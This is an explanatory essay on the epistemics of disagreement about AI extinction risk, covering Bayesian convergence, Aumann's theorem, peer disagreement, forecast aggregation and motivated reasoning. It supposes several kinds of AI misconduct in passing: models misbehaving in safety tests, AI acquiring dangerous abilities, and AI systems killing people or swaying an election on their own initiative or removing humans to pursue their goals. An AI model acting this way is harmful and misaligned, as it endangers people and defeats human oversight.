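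This kind of doubt can keep Cora and Dan from ever agreeing. Suppose an institute repeatedly runs the same safety test on AI models and publishes how often they misbehave. Dan is 99% sure that the rate will settle within a point of 60% if the risk is real and within a point of 40% if it isn't. Cora is 99% sure that the two figures are 70% and 30%. Each leaves a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the test, in which case all rates are equally likely whether or not the risk is real.

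After many thousands of runs, the rate of misbehavior settles at 60%. Dan considers this result almost 5,000 times more likely if the risk is real, so his credence in the risk rises above 99.9%. The result fits neither of Cora's predictions, so she can only conclude that she misunderstood the test. That would mean its results have no bearing on the risk, so her credence stays at 0.1%. Both now expect the models to misbehave in 60% of future runs, but they disagree almost completely about whether the risk is real.

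Reducing Cora's doubt from 1% to one in a million would not help, because after enough runs it would still be the only explanation left. If she had no doubt at all, she would have to attribute the 60% to luck. Since 60% is closer to 70% than to 30%, she would become sure the risk was real. The standard convergence results rely on people behaving like this, and Acemoglu and colleagues reasonably find it unappealing that such people never question their assumptions, whatever they see. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey of the field, gives a similar example in which two people end up with different beliefs whatever the data are.

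Acemoglu and colleagues proved that every standard model of learning has this weakness. Any amount of uncertainty, however small, can take a form that leaves both people nearly certain they will always disagree substantially. This can happen even when both expect the same rates. Under some extra technical conditions, agreement survives if the probabilities they give to more surprising rates fall very quickly, as in a bell curve, but can fail if those probabilities fall slowly.

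This result shows what can happen with unlimited data, but it doesn't show that small doubts usually keep people apart. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that two people with very small doubts will come close to agreeing for long stretches before they diverge again, so someone who watches for only a few decades might never see them diverge. Two people can also agree about what the evidence will look like and still disagree about what it implies, which is the more useful lesson for AI. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did roughly this when they made similar short-term forecasts about AI and very different ones about extinction.

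People also disagree about the value of individual pieces of evidence. For the two participants described above, a positive finding from METR would have multiplied the worried person's odds by about 1.5 and the other person's by about 1.1.

### One observation, opposite conclusions

So far, whenever Cora and Dan both moved, they moved in the same direction. But sometimes the same observation makes one person more confident and another less. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this can follow from ordinary probability theory, though psychologists have often treated it as a clear sign of irrationality.

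In one of their examples, Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game in a common room. Alice and Bob walk past and see that white is ahead. Suppose both start 50% confident that Smith is the better player, and both think the better player would be ahead by this stage 80% of the time. Alice is 90% sure that Smith is playing white, and Bob is 90% sure that Jones is.

If Smith is better, Alice should give white a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of being ahead. If Jones is better, she should give it a 26% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8 in Smith's favour, so seeing white ahead raises her credence that he is the better player to 74%. Bob's probabilities are reversed, so his credence falls to 26%. They started with the same credence and saw the same board, but they now disagree because they differ on an auxiliary belief, a belief about something else that affects what the observation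 means. Here that belief is about who has white, so they could resolve the disagreement by asking.

Jern and colleagues showed that the same observation can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions when another factor also affects the observation and the two people disagree about that factor. If they agree on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis, it can only move them in the same direction. When the researchers simulated situations involving such a factor with randomly chosen probabilities, the two people ended up further apart in between 5% and 12% of trials. This outcome is therefore uncommon, but it doesn't require a specially constructed example.

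Jern and colleagues applied the idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and each side became more confident. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She also thinks that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study's result no better than a coin flip. She can then reasonably discount the study that goes against her. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88% after she reads both studies, while that of Bob, whose views are the reverse of hers, falls from 20% to about 12%. They don't claim that the people in the experiment reasoned like this, only that the results don't rule it out.

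Auxiliary beliefs can also lead people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence about AI. Some of Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participants said they would be partly reassured if METR found dangerous abilities, because it would show that testers were catching them early. Others thought it would mean that dangerous systems were arriving sooner. The split over explosive economic growth similarly depended on whether participants thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

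The same could happen after an incident in which an AI system does something dangerous and its operators stop it in time. Jern and colleagues discuss a 1991 study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each group became more confident. One person may think every complex system breaks down sometimes and what matters is whether the safeguards hold. Another may think a safe system wouldn't have broken down at all. They won't resolve much by arguing about the incident until they discuss how safe systems normally fail.

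Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out a limit on this defence. In the standard theory, rational people can't predict which way new evidence will shift their beliefs. If Bob knows before he looks at the board that it will make him more confident in Jones, whatever is on it, he should be more confident already. Dorst thinks that people do predictably polarize, and he gives up some of the standard assumptions to argue that this can be rational. Under those assumptions, though, people can't defend themselves by appealing to auxiliary beliefs if they know in January that the year's AI news, whatever it is, will make them surer of what they already think.

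### Where a prior on AI risk comes from

People usually base their prior for something that has never happened on a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar. They look at how often the outcome occurred in those cases and adjust from there.

Suppose Cora thinks of AI as a technology. She lists 1,000 important technologies and notes that none of them wiped out humanity. A traditional rule estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened in *n* tries as 1/(*n* + 2), which gives her about 0.1%. Dan thinks of AI as the arrival of a more intelligent species. He guesses that such arrivals are fatal to the less intelligent species about half the time, and that there is an even chance that this is the right comparison for AI, which gives him 25%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 333 before either has considered any facts about how AI systems work.

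The real participants' starting points differed in a similar way. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. Some of them expected AI to remain a tool and to affect the world much as the internet has. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

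Neither class fits AI well. Earlier technologies did not make plans of their own, and the concerned participants' main worry is that AI systems will. The fact that no past technology has killed everyone is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to count one that had. The species comparison leaves out that people design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. The extinctions on different continents are also hardly independent cases, since humans were the newcomers each time.

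Even people who accept the species comparison can use different examples of it. One skeptic asked who in their right mind would try to hunt down every last cockroach. This is a fair objection to the idea that a superior species will set out to destroy an inferior one. But people didn't have to want the large mammals gone to wipe many of them out, and the concerned participants worried about extinction as a side effect as well as a goal.

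Some skeptics made the related argument that an AI system could have an enormous range of goals, and that only a small share of them call for getting rid of humans. That share also depends on what one counts. It is small if one counts only goals that are about killing people, but could be much larger if one includes every goal that an AI could pursue more easily with people out of the way.

Evidence can help people choose between reference classes, because different classes lead to different predictions. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If we treat the two groups' outlooks as rival hypotheses, a positive finding would favour the concerned outlook by 25 to 1. The absence of such a finding by 2030 would favour the skeptical outlook by 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. Both groups'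 forecasts make this second result more likely, but it would be weaker evidence about whose outlook is better.

### Too little evidence to merge on

Humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe at most once, so nobody will have a long run of outcomes like the coin flips in the simulation. The evidence that would settle the question will arrive either in 2100 or with a catastrophe before then.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against the risk, but very weak evidence. Suppose Dan spreads his 25% evenly over 75 years. If the risk is real, each of those years still has a 74 in 75 chance of passing quietly, so the first quiet year lowers his credence only from 25% to about 24.7%. After ten quiet years, it would be about 22%. If he expects most of the danger to come later in the century, it should fall even less. Cora's credence would fall too, but too little for anyone to notice.

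Alarming events would carry more information, but not enough to bring someone like Cora close to Dan. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would worry the skeptics most. A positive finding from METR would take the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%. Two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people would take them to 1.3%, and an AI influencing a democratic election on its own initiative would take them to 1.5%. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios between about 10 and 15. If all three events happened and were independent, multiplying the ratios would take the median skeptic to about 67%. But a world with one of them is more likely to have the others, so the true figure should be lower. The median skeptic also gave each of the three at most a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

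A person who expects the danger to arrive after 2100 can also accept a lot of bad news about AI without raising their forecast for 2100 very much. One skeptic said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

### Are some priors simply unreasonable?

Some priors are certainly mistakes, though a difference in priors doesn't necessarily mean that one person has made one. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a disease, but starts from 20% because it feels right, has ignored something she knows. The skeptic who expected their own forecast to rise had also made a mistake, and corrected it.

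It is harder to find a rule that Cora or Dan breaks. Nielsen and Stewart consider several candidates. One is that people should never give zero probability to anything possible, but neither Cora nor Dan does. Nobody can fully obey this rule, since someone who thinks a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1 can't give each of the infinitely many exact values a positive probability. Another is that credences should match known objective chances, as the doctor's should, but nobody knows the objective chance of an AI catastrophe. A third is that people's priors should be similar enough for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to apply. Nielsen and Stewart object that nothing independently justifies this requirement, because there is no privileged prior that everyone else's should resemble.

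Their argument is convincing against the idea that good reasoning and shared evidence guarantee agreement, but it doesn't establish that every consistent prior is as good as any other. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. If they are right, at least one of Cora and Dan is wrong, but that view gives no way to tell which, and each could cite it against the other.

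A more productive question is what else a person has to believe to hold their prior. Suppose Cora agrees that the species comparison, if it applied, would mean a 50% chance of extinction by 2100. Giving the comparison a 2% chance of applying would put her at 1% or more, ten times her stated credence. To stay at 0.1%, she could be at least 99.8% sure that the comparison is wrong, which is a lot of confidence to have about an analogy. Or she could think that the danger would come after 2100 even if the comparison is right. The skeptics' median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans suggests that many of them think this.

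Dan's 25% estimate also commits him to a view about the species comparison. If he thinks the record of past technologies implies almost no risk, he has to give the comparison at least a one in four chance of applying, and a higher chance if he thinks extinction would be less than certain even then. He should be able to explain why a handful of extinctions, all caused by the same species, deserve that much weight in a forecast about machines that people build.

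Forecasting records don't yet discredit either starting point. The two groups in the 2022 tournament have been about equally accurate so far, but questions that resolve within three years are a poor test of whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species.

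## Should the fact that an informed person disagrees change your view?

So far Cora and Dan have worked from evidence about AI. But each also knows that the other is well informed and has reached a very different number, and that is evidence too. Dan may know something Cora doesn't, or she may have made a mistake he avoided. In the standard model of rational belief, this evidence is strong enough that two people with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing.

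### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors (updated credences) for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows the other knows it, each knows the other knows they know it, and so on without end. The theorem applies even if the two have seen completely different evidence and never share it.

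Aumann gives an example with four abstract possibilities, which can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Cards 1 and 4 are red, and cards 2 and 3 are black. A dealer draws one at random, tells Ella only whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Finn only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of information the other has. The card is the 1, so Ella hears that it is low and Finn hears that it is not the 4. Ella puts the chance that it is red at one in two, and Finn puts it at one in three.

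Each can already work out the other's estimate, and they still disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their estimates are not common knowledge. Finn can't rule out that the card is the 3. If it were, Ella would know only that it was high, and couldn't tell whether Finn's estimate was one in three or, if Finn had heard that it was the 4, 100%.

Now they take turns to announce their estimates and nothing else.

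| Speaker | Chance of red | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ella | 50% | Nothing, because she would say 50% for low or high |
| Finn | 33% | The card is not the 4, which Ella already knew |
| Ella | 50% | The card is not the 3 |
| Finn | 50% | Nothing more, and they agree |

Ella's second announcement changes Finn's mind even though it repeats her first. If the dealer had told her the card was high, Finn's answer would have left only the 3, which is black, and her estimate would have dropped to 0%. It didn't, so Finn can rule out the 3.

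The proof of the theorem uses the same idea. By the end, it is common knowledge that the card is the 1 or the 2. If Ella's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same whatever she might have learned within that set of possibilities, so it must equal the chance of red across the whole set. The same goes for Finn's. That chance depends only on their shared prior, so their estimates must be the same.

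Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that exchanges like this always end in agreement if each person's information can take only finitely many forms. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains that this is because announcing the two estimates must reveal something as long as they differ, and there are only finitely many things to reveal. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for as many rounds as you like and then suddenly agree.

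Two people can agree without having used all their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and then estimate the chance that the dice match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they rolled. Such cases are rare in theory, but in practice people who hear that a friend's credence is 70% can seldom work out what evidence the friend has seen, so they do much better to ask for the reasons.

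### Are most disagreements dishonest?

If Cora and Dan were like Ella and Finn, Cora could not predict whether Dan's next estimate would be higher or lower than the one she had just given. If she expected him to give a higher number even after considering hers, she would be expecting him to have good reasons for it, and should already have raised her own. Which of them had the higher estimate would therefore keep changing. Aaronson says he often sees this in mathematics, where two people arguing at a blackboard may have swapped sides five minutes later. This did not happen in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, where a participant could have safely predicted, at any point in the eight weeks, which group's next forecasts would be higher.

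Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, concluded from this kind of mismatch that most real disagreement is not an honest attempt to find the truth. They first argue that Aumann's result survives when people are less than ideal. For example, if Cora and Dan each see only a small chance that the other is insincere or has misheard, the gap between their estimates should be correspondingly small. The result depends mainly on the assumption of a common prior.

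So people must have different priors, and Cowen and Hanson think the most important difference is that each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people readily criticize this self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break the standards they hold others to. This can happen without anyone lying, because people can deceive themselves about why they are so confident.

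Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. If one person in ten thousand were free of the fault, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of people should have stopped disagreeing in this way. They know of no such pair, though it isn't obvious how anyone would hear about one.

Their explanation, a belief in one's own superior judgement, could account for why Cora and Dan don't change their minds, but not for why the superforecasters mostly ended up with low numbers and the AI safety researchers with high ones. The two groups' use of different reference classes explains that better, but then each group needs some reason to trust its own.

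Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that it is hard to justify a disagreement that comes from different priors. Two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and they attribute this to their priors, which came perhaps from genes or upbringing. Hanson requires each astronomer's prior to be consistent with what they believe about how they got it. So if an astronomer thinks an infinite universe would be just as likely had the two of them received each other's priors, they must have the same prior about it. To keep a different one, each has to believe that the process that produced their own prior was correlated with the size of the universe, and that the other's was correlated with it only through their own. Ordinary genetic inheritance gives neither of them grounds to believe this.

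Suppose Cora admits that she thinks of AI as one more technology because she studied economic history, and that she would have started from the species comparison if she had made different friends at university. Her choice of friends had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. On Hanson's argument, she can't favour her starting point just because it is hers, and Dan can't favour his either if he picked it up from the forums he happened to read.

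Some priors have better origins than that. A superforecaster may start from base rates because doing so worked on hundreds of earlier questions. Hanson would call this information rather than a prior, in which case Dan should take it into account too. The argument also gives Cora no replacement for her prior, and any replacement would have a history of its own. A critic can reject the idea of judging a prior from a standpoint before it, since all reasoning has to start somewhere. Hanson thinks the argument usually favours a common prior, but it is more convincing as a reason to check where a starting assumption came from, and to hold it less firmly if it arose by accident.

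### People don't meet the theorem's conditions

Aumann saw that his result could count against the idea of common priors, because people who respect each other do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, because those people might also suspect each other of systematic errors.

The other conditions are demanding too. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that the proof relies on but the usual statement of the theorem omits. Two of these are that both people commonly know what their shared prior is and that they commonly know that each of them updates by the rules of probability. Lederman shows that if any one of the four is weakened in a natural way, two people can share a prior, commonly know each other's credences and still disagree. His examples of people who seem to do this reasonably are scientists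 who have debated each other for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial.

This is compatible with Cowen and Hanson's claim that small doubts allow only small gaps, because in practice the doubts are often large. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the participants who thought the other group had its facts wrong were far from having common knowledge of each other's rationality.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for continued disagreement. Aaronson proved that the number of messages two people with a common prior must exchange to agree depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. Cowen and Hanson report that about a thousand bits of conversation, less than a page of text, would give a 90% chance of agreement to within ten percentage points. But two people who put AI risk at 0.12% and 10% would agree by that standard, even though their estimates differ more than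 eightyfold.

A transcript of two people failing to converge doesn't prove that either was irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation between people with a common prior, provided that nobody claims complete certainty and then fails to persuade the other. Eight weeks of one side saying 25% and the other saying 0.1% would qualify. But the background information needed to make such an exchange rational can be very contrived, so the proof doesn't make it likely that the participants were reasoning perfectly.

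### What philosophers say about peers

Philosophers have mostly asked what you should do when you find that an epistemic peer disagrees with you. They disagree about it.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It seems clear that both should lose confidence, and that neither should favour their own answer just because it is theirs. The equal weight view extends this to other disagreements between peers. In Adam Elga's version, you estimate, before thinking about the question, how likely you are to be the one who is right if you and a peer disagree. If your estimate is 50%, it should still be 50% once you do disagree. Otherwise you could disagree with a peer a hundred times, side with yourself each time, and conclude that you were the better judge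 without checking any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly objects that this neglects the original evidence. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly, and the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50% only because one of them misread the evidence. On Kelly's total evidence view, what they should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who read the evidence correctly should usually move less.

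Kelly may be right about which credence the evidence supports, but a person can't follow his advice without knowing whether they are the one who read the evidence correctly. Both people think they are. They could settle a disagreement over a restaurant bill with a calculator, but nobody can check an extinction forecast that way.

Permissivists reject an assumption behind this dispute, that a body of evidence supports only one credence in a claim. They think two people can have the same evidence, disagree and both be fully rational. Lederman defends the assumption against the argument from Aumann's theorem.

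If permissivism is true, Dan's 25% doesn't have to mean that Cora has made a mistake. But a permissivist can think the evidence allows any credence from 2% to 5% without thinking it allows every credence from 0.1% to 25%. And if Cora defends her 0.1% by saying that several credences are reasonable, including 25%, she can't also say that people who plan around 25% are being foolish.

### Who counts as a peer?

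Elga noticed that his equal weight view has less force on the questions people care most about. He considers two friends who disagree about abortion and about many connected matters, such as which moral principles are sound and what has a soul. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these matters, and therefore less likely to be right about abortion. Neither counts the other as a peer, so the view doesn't require them to split the difference.

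Disagreement about AI risk similarly extends to related questions. Dan may think that Cora misjudges how fast AI will advance, how AI systems acquire goals and which history is relevant. If so, he has no obvious reason to treat her as equally reliable about the risk itself.

The worry is that this lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. A person who thinks the earth is flat also thinks that astronomers are wrong about gravity, photographs and the honesty of space agencies, and could therefore decide that no astronomer is a peer. Christensen answers that you should judge the other person's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. The flat-earther then can't count astronomers as less reliable because they believe the earth is round, or because they believe anything that depends on it. But when a question is bound up with many other disagreements, setting aside everything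 in dispute may leave very little basis for judging anyone's reliability.

That would weaken Dan's position as well as Cora's. If he has no independent way to compare their reliability, he has no independent reason to think he is more reliable than she is. Elga's point may excuse him from moving to the midpoint, but it doesn't justify the confidence he had before he met her.

The AI dispute is easier to assess than the one about abortion, because the two sides agree on many near-term forecasts and there are several neutral things to check, including how accurate a person's past forecasts were, whether they understand how AI systems work, and whether they can state the opposing case accurately. Dan can also ask whether he would have chosen Cora as an adviser before he heard her estimate. If he would have welcomed a superforecaster's opinion and lost interest only on hearing that it was 0.1%,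 he has discounted her opinion because she disagrees with him. If he already knew that she hadn't read the research, he has a good reason to give her opinion less weight.

### There is more than one middle

Suppose Dan and Cora do count each other as peers and want to meet in the middle. Cowen and Hanson point out that there are "many ways to define middle", and for very small probabilities the choice matters a great deal. The final median was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptic group. Here are several ways to combine them.

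| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | about 10% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | about 1.7% |
| Pool independent evidence, from a shared prior of 5% | about 0.6% |
| Pool independent evidence, from a shared prior of 1% | about 3% |
| Pool independent evidence, from a shared prior of 0.1% | about 23% |

The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. Their product is about 1 to 3,329, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 58.

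The last three rows combine the two people's evidence as if it were separate. If both started at 0.1%, even the skeptic's evidence slightly supported the worry, because it raised their credence to 0.12%. Adding it to the worried person's evidence gives 23%, which is higher than either person's credence before the two were combined. The LessWrong review has a similar example, in which two people who are both 90% sure that a coin is biased towards heads learn each other's opinion and correctly move to about 94%. However, the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had spent weeks sharing their evidence, so most of it was not separate, and combining it this way would count it twice.

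Averaging the probabilities makes sense if you think one of the two people has the right credence and each is equally likely to be that person. But the result depends on whether you apply Bayes' rule before or after averaging. Cora and Dan start with credences of 0.1% and 25%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. If they average first and then update, they get about 59%. If they update first and then average, they get about 39%. The geometric mean of their odds gives the same answer in either order.

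The geometric mean is also flawed, because it gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. Combining 20% with one skeptic's forecast of one in a billion gives about 0.002%, and a single forecast of zero makes the result zero. A plain average of two forecasts gives similar influence to the more alarmed person, because it can never fall below half of the higher forecast.

The choice of averaging method also matters for people who give their opponents only a little weight. If a skeptic at 0.12% gives the worried side a 5% weight, a weighted average of probabilities raises their estimate ninefold, to about 1.1%, while a weighted geometric mean of the odds raises it only to about 0.16%. If a worried person at 20% gives the skeptics the same weight, their estimate falls to about 19% when averaging probabilities and 16% when using odds. So a skeptic who averages probabilities can stay near 0.1% only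 by giving the worried side almost no weight, while a worried person can give the skeptics 5% and hardly move.

With larger groups, people often use the median. The median of all 22 final forecasts in the study was 2.2%, halfway between the highest forecast from a skeptic (2%) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4%). The mean was about 12%. Neither figure is a neutral estimate of what informed people think, because of how the organisers chose the participants.

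### Can a track record show whom to trust?

If one side had a better forecasting record, both could agree to give it more weight. The 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 offer a way to check. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

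The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened on four measures:

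| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. Each of the four results favours their outlook over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 2 to 4, but the results are far from independent because they all depend heavily on how fast language models improved.

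A worried reader could reasonably give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress. But experts expected too much progress in climate technology, and were less accurate there than the superforecasters. Equipment that removes carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Perhaps experts generally expect more change than superforecasters do, which would make them more accurate only when a field moves quickly.

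Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely people thought the long-run catastrophes were, so neither skeptics nor worried people can dismiss the other side as bad forecasters. But a general accuracy score across several unrelated subjects could hide a link between judging AI well and worrying about it. Forecasting a benchmark score is also a different skill from judging whether people could keep control of systems that don't yet exist.

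The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a much larger gain than anyone could have made by picking the right group. This is a good reason to take other informed people's forecasts seriously on questions like these. It is weaker support for using the median on extinction, where there are no results yet to show whether the two sides' errors cancel out.

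The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' outlook by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

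## When is refusing to update a bias?

People who don't change their minds after hearing new evidence may have an unusual prior, or a good reason to trust their own judgement over someone else's. Refusing to update is a bias when something irrelevant to whether a claim is true, such as a salary or a wish not to look foolish, affects how they handle the evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People readily see it in their opponents, but researchers have struggled to demonstrate it because an honest person with a strong prior can react to a study exactly as a motivated person would.

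### Does unwelcome evidence make people dig in?

The best-known experiment is Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper's 1979 experiment on the death penalty. They had students read two invented studies with conflicting results, and swapped the methods so that the same method produced evidence for the death penalty for some students and against it for others. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better done. The evidence that they really became more convinced is weaker, because the students themselves judged how much their views had changed.

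Dan Kahan, a law professor, and his colleagues later asked whether being good with numbers protects people from bias. They showed participants a table of results in which comparing raw counts led to one conclusion and comparing proportions, the correct method, led to the opposite one. Numerate people were more likely to get the answer right when the table was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about a gun law, they did well mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so numerate members of the two parties disagreed more than less numerate members did. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results, so it is poor support for the popular claim that clever people are better at fooling themselves.

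Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project traces polarization on issues like climate change and nuclear power to people's ties with groups that share their values. Political outlook is only a stand-in for those ties, since few people spend much time thinking about politics. If that is right, people with no strong party loyalty could still become polarized about AI. Thinking harder may not help much. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself didn't.

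In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a more worrying result. They gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim, sometimes followed by a correction. When the claim was that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion, conservatives who read the correction believed it more strongly than those who didn't. If this "backfire effect" were common, arguing with committed opponents would strengthen the beliefs it was meant to change. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested dozens of corrections on thousands of people and didn't find the effect, though they chose charged political subjects on which it should have been easy to find. People generally moved towards the facts, even unwelcome ones.

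Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* reports the same result from a large collection of persuasion experiments. People who started on opposite sides of a political question tended to move in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts. Like Cora and Dan, they could all respond to the evidence and remain about as far apart as before. A lasting disagreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone is ignoring the evidence. But Coppock's experiments are better evidence that people update in the right direction than that they update far enough.

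### What facts did to conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had used counterevidence that was too weak or too general. Many researchers had thought that believers resist counterevidence because conspiracy theories meet their psychological needs. Costello and his colleagues asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it. Some then discussed the theory with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their particular reasons, while others chatted with the model about something unrelated.

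The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%.

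That reanalysis came from the original team, so new data are more reassuring. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they worked. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the AI's replies, told it to inform rather than persuade, and replaced the whole conversation with a single tailored message. The effect persisted in every case. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning.

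Many of the believers therefore seem to have lacked good counterarguments to their own reasons for believing. They probably weren't just deferring to a machine that seemed neutral or responding to its politeness. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the method works even on new theories. It describes experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Investigators knew little about either event at the time, and the chatbot said so when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

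But all these people had agreed to take part in a study. Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, outside researchers whose commentary appears in the NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, think the main difficulty is getting people with entrenched beliefs to talk to such a program at all.

One conversation apparently moved conspiracy believers more than 80 hours moved the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, but percentages exaggerate the difference. A 20% reduction takes someone who is 80% sure of a theory to 64%, which divides their odds by a little over 2. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and multiplied their odds by the same amount would reach only about 0.2%. The median skeptic reached 0.12%, which is less movement, but not dramatically less. The conspiracy believers were also often hearing the relevant facts for the first time, while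 the skeptics had already considered many of the arguments in the earlier tournament. The comparison therefore doesn't show that superforecasters are more stubborn than conspiracy believers.

### A strong prior can look like a motive

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes the two most common ways of testing for motivated reasoning. In one, used in the death-penalty experiment, researchers describe identical methods but vary whether the conclusion is welcome or unwelcome. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Researchers mean to change only whether people want to believe the information, but they also change how plausible it is, given what people already think, or how reliable its source seems. If people respond differently, the experiment can't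 show whether the cause was what they wanted to believe or what they already believed.

Take Gita, who is 90% sure that a school reform works and has no stake in whether it does. She thinks that half of all studies on the subject are reliable, meaning that they always get the right answer, and that the other half are no better than a coin flip. She then reads one new study. Bayes' rule gives these results:

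| | The study finds that the reform works | The study finds that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is reliable | 64% | 17% |
| Chance that the reform works | 96% | 75% |

Gita is right to think much less of the study when she disagrees with its result, even though its methods are the same either way. If she has good reason to think a result is false, that result is evidence that something went wrong in the study. In the death-penalty experiment, she would look biased for judging the study this way.

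This undermines a popular test for bias, asking whether someone would have accepted the same study if it had come out the other way. Gita would have, and she isn't biased. She would be wrong, though, to read the unwelcome study and stay at 90%. She can lower her trust in the study to 17%, but she still has to lower her confidence in the reform to 75%. If she next reads an equally good study that supports the reform, she should return to exactly 90%. To end up more confident than she began, as the students said they did, she would need a further belief, such as the one about biased experts in Jern and colleagues' model.

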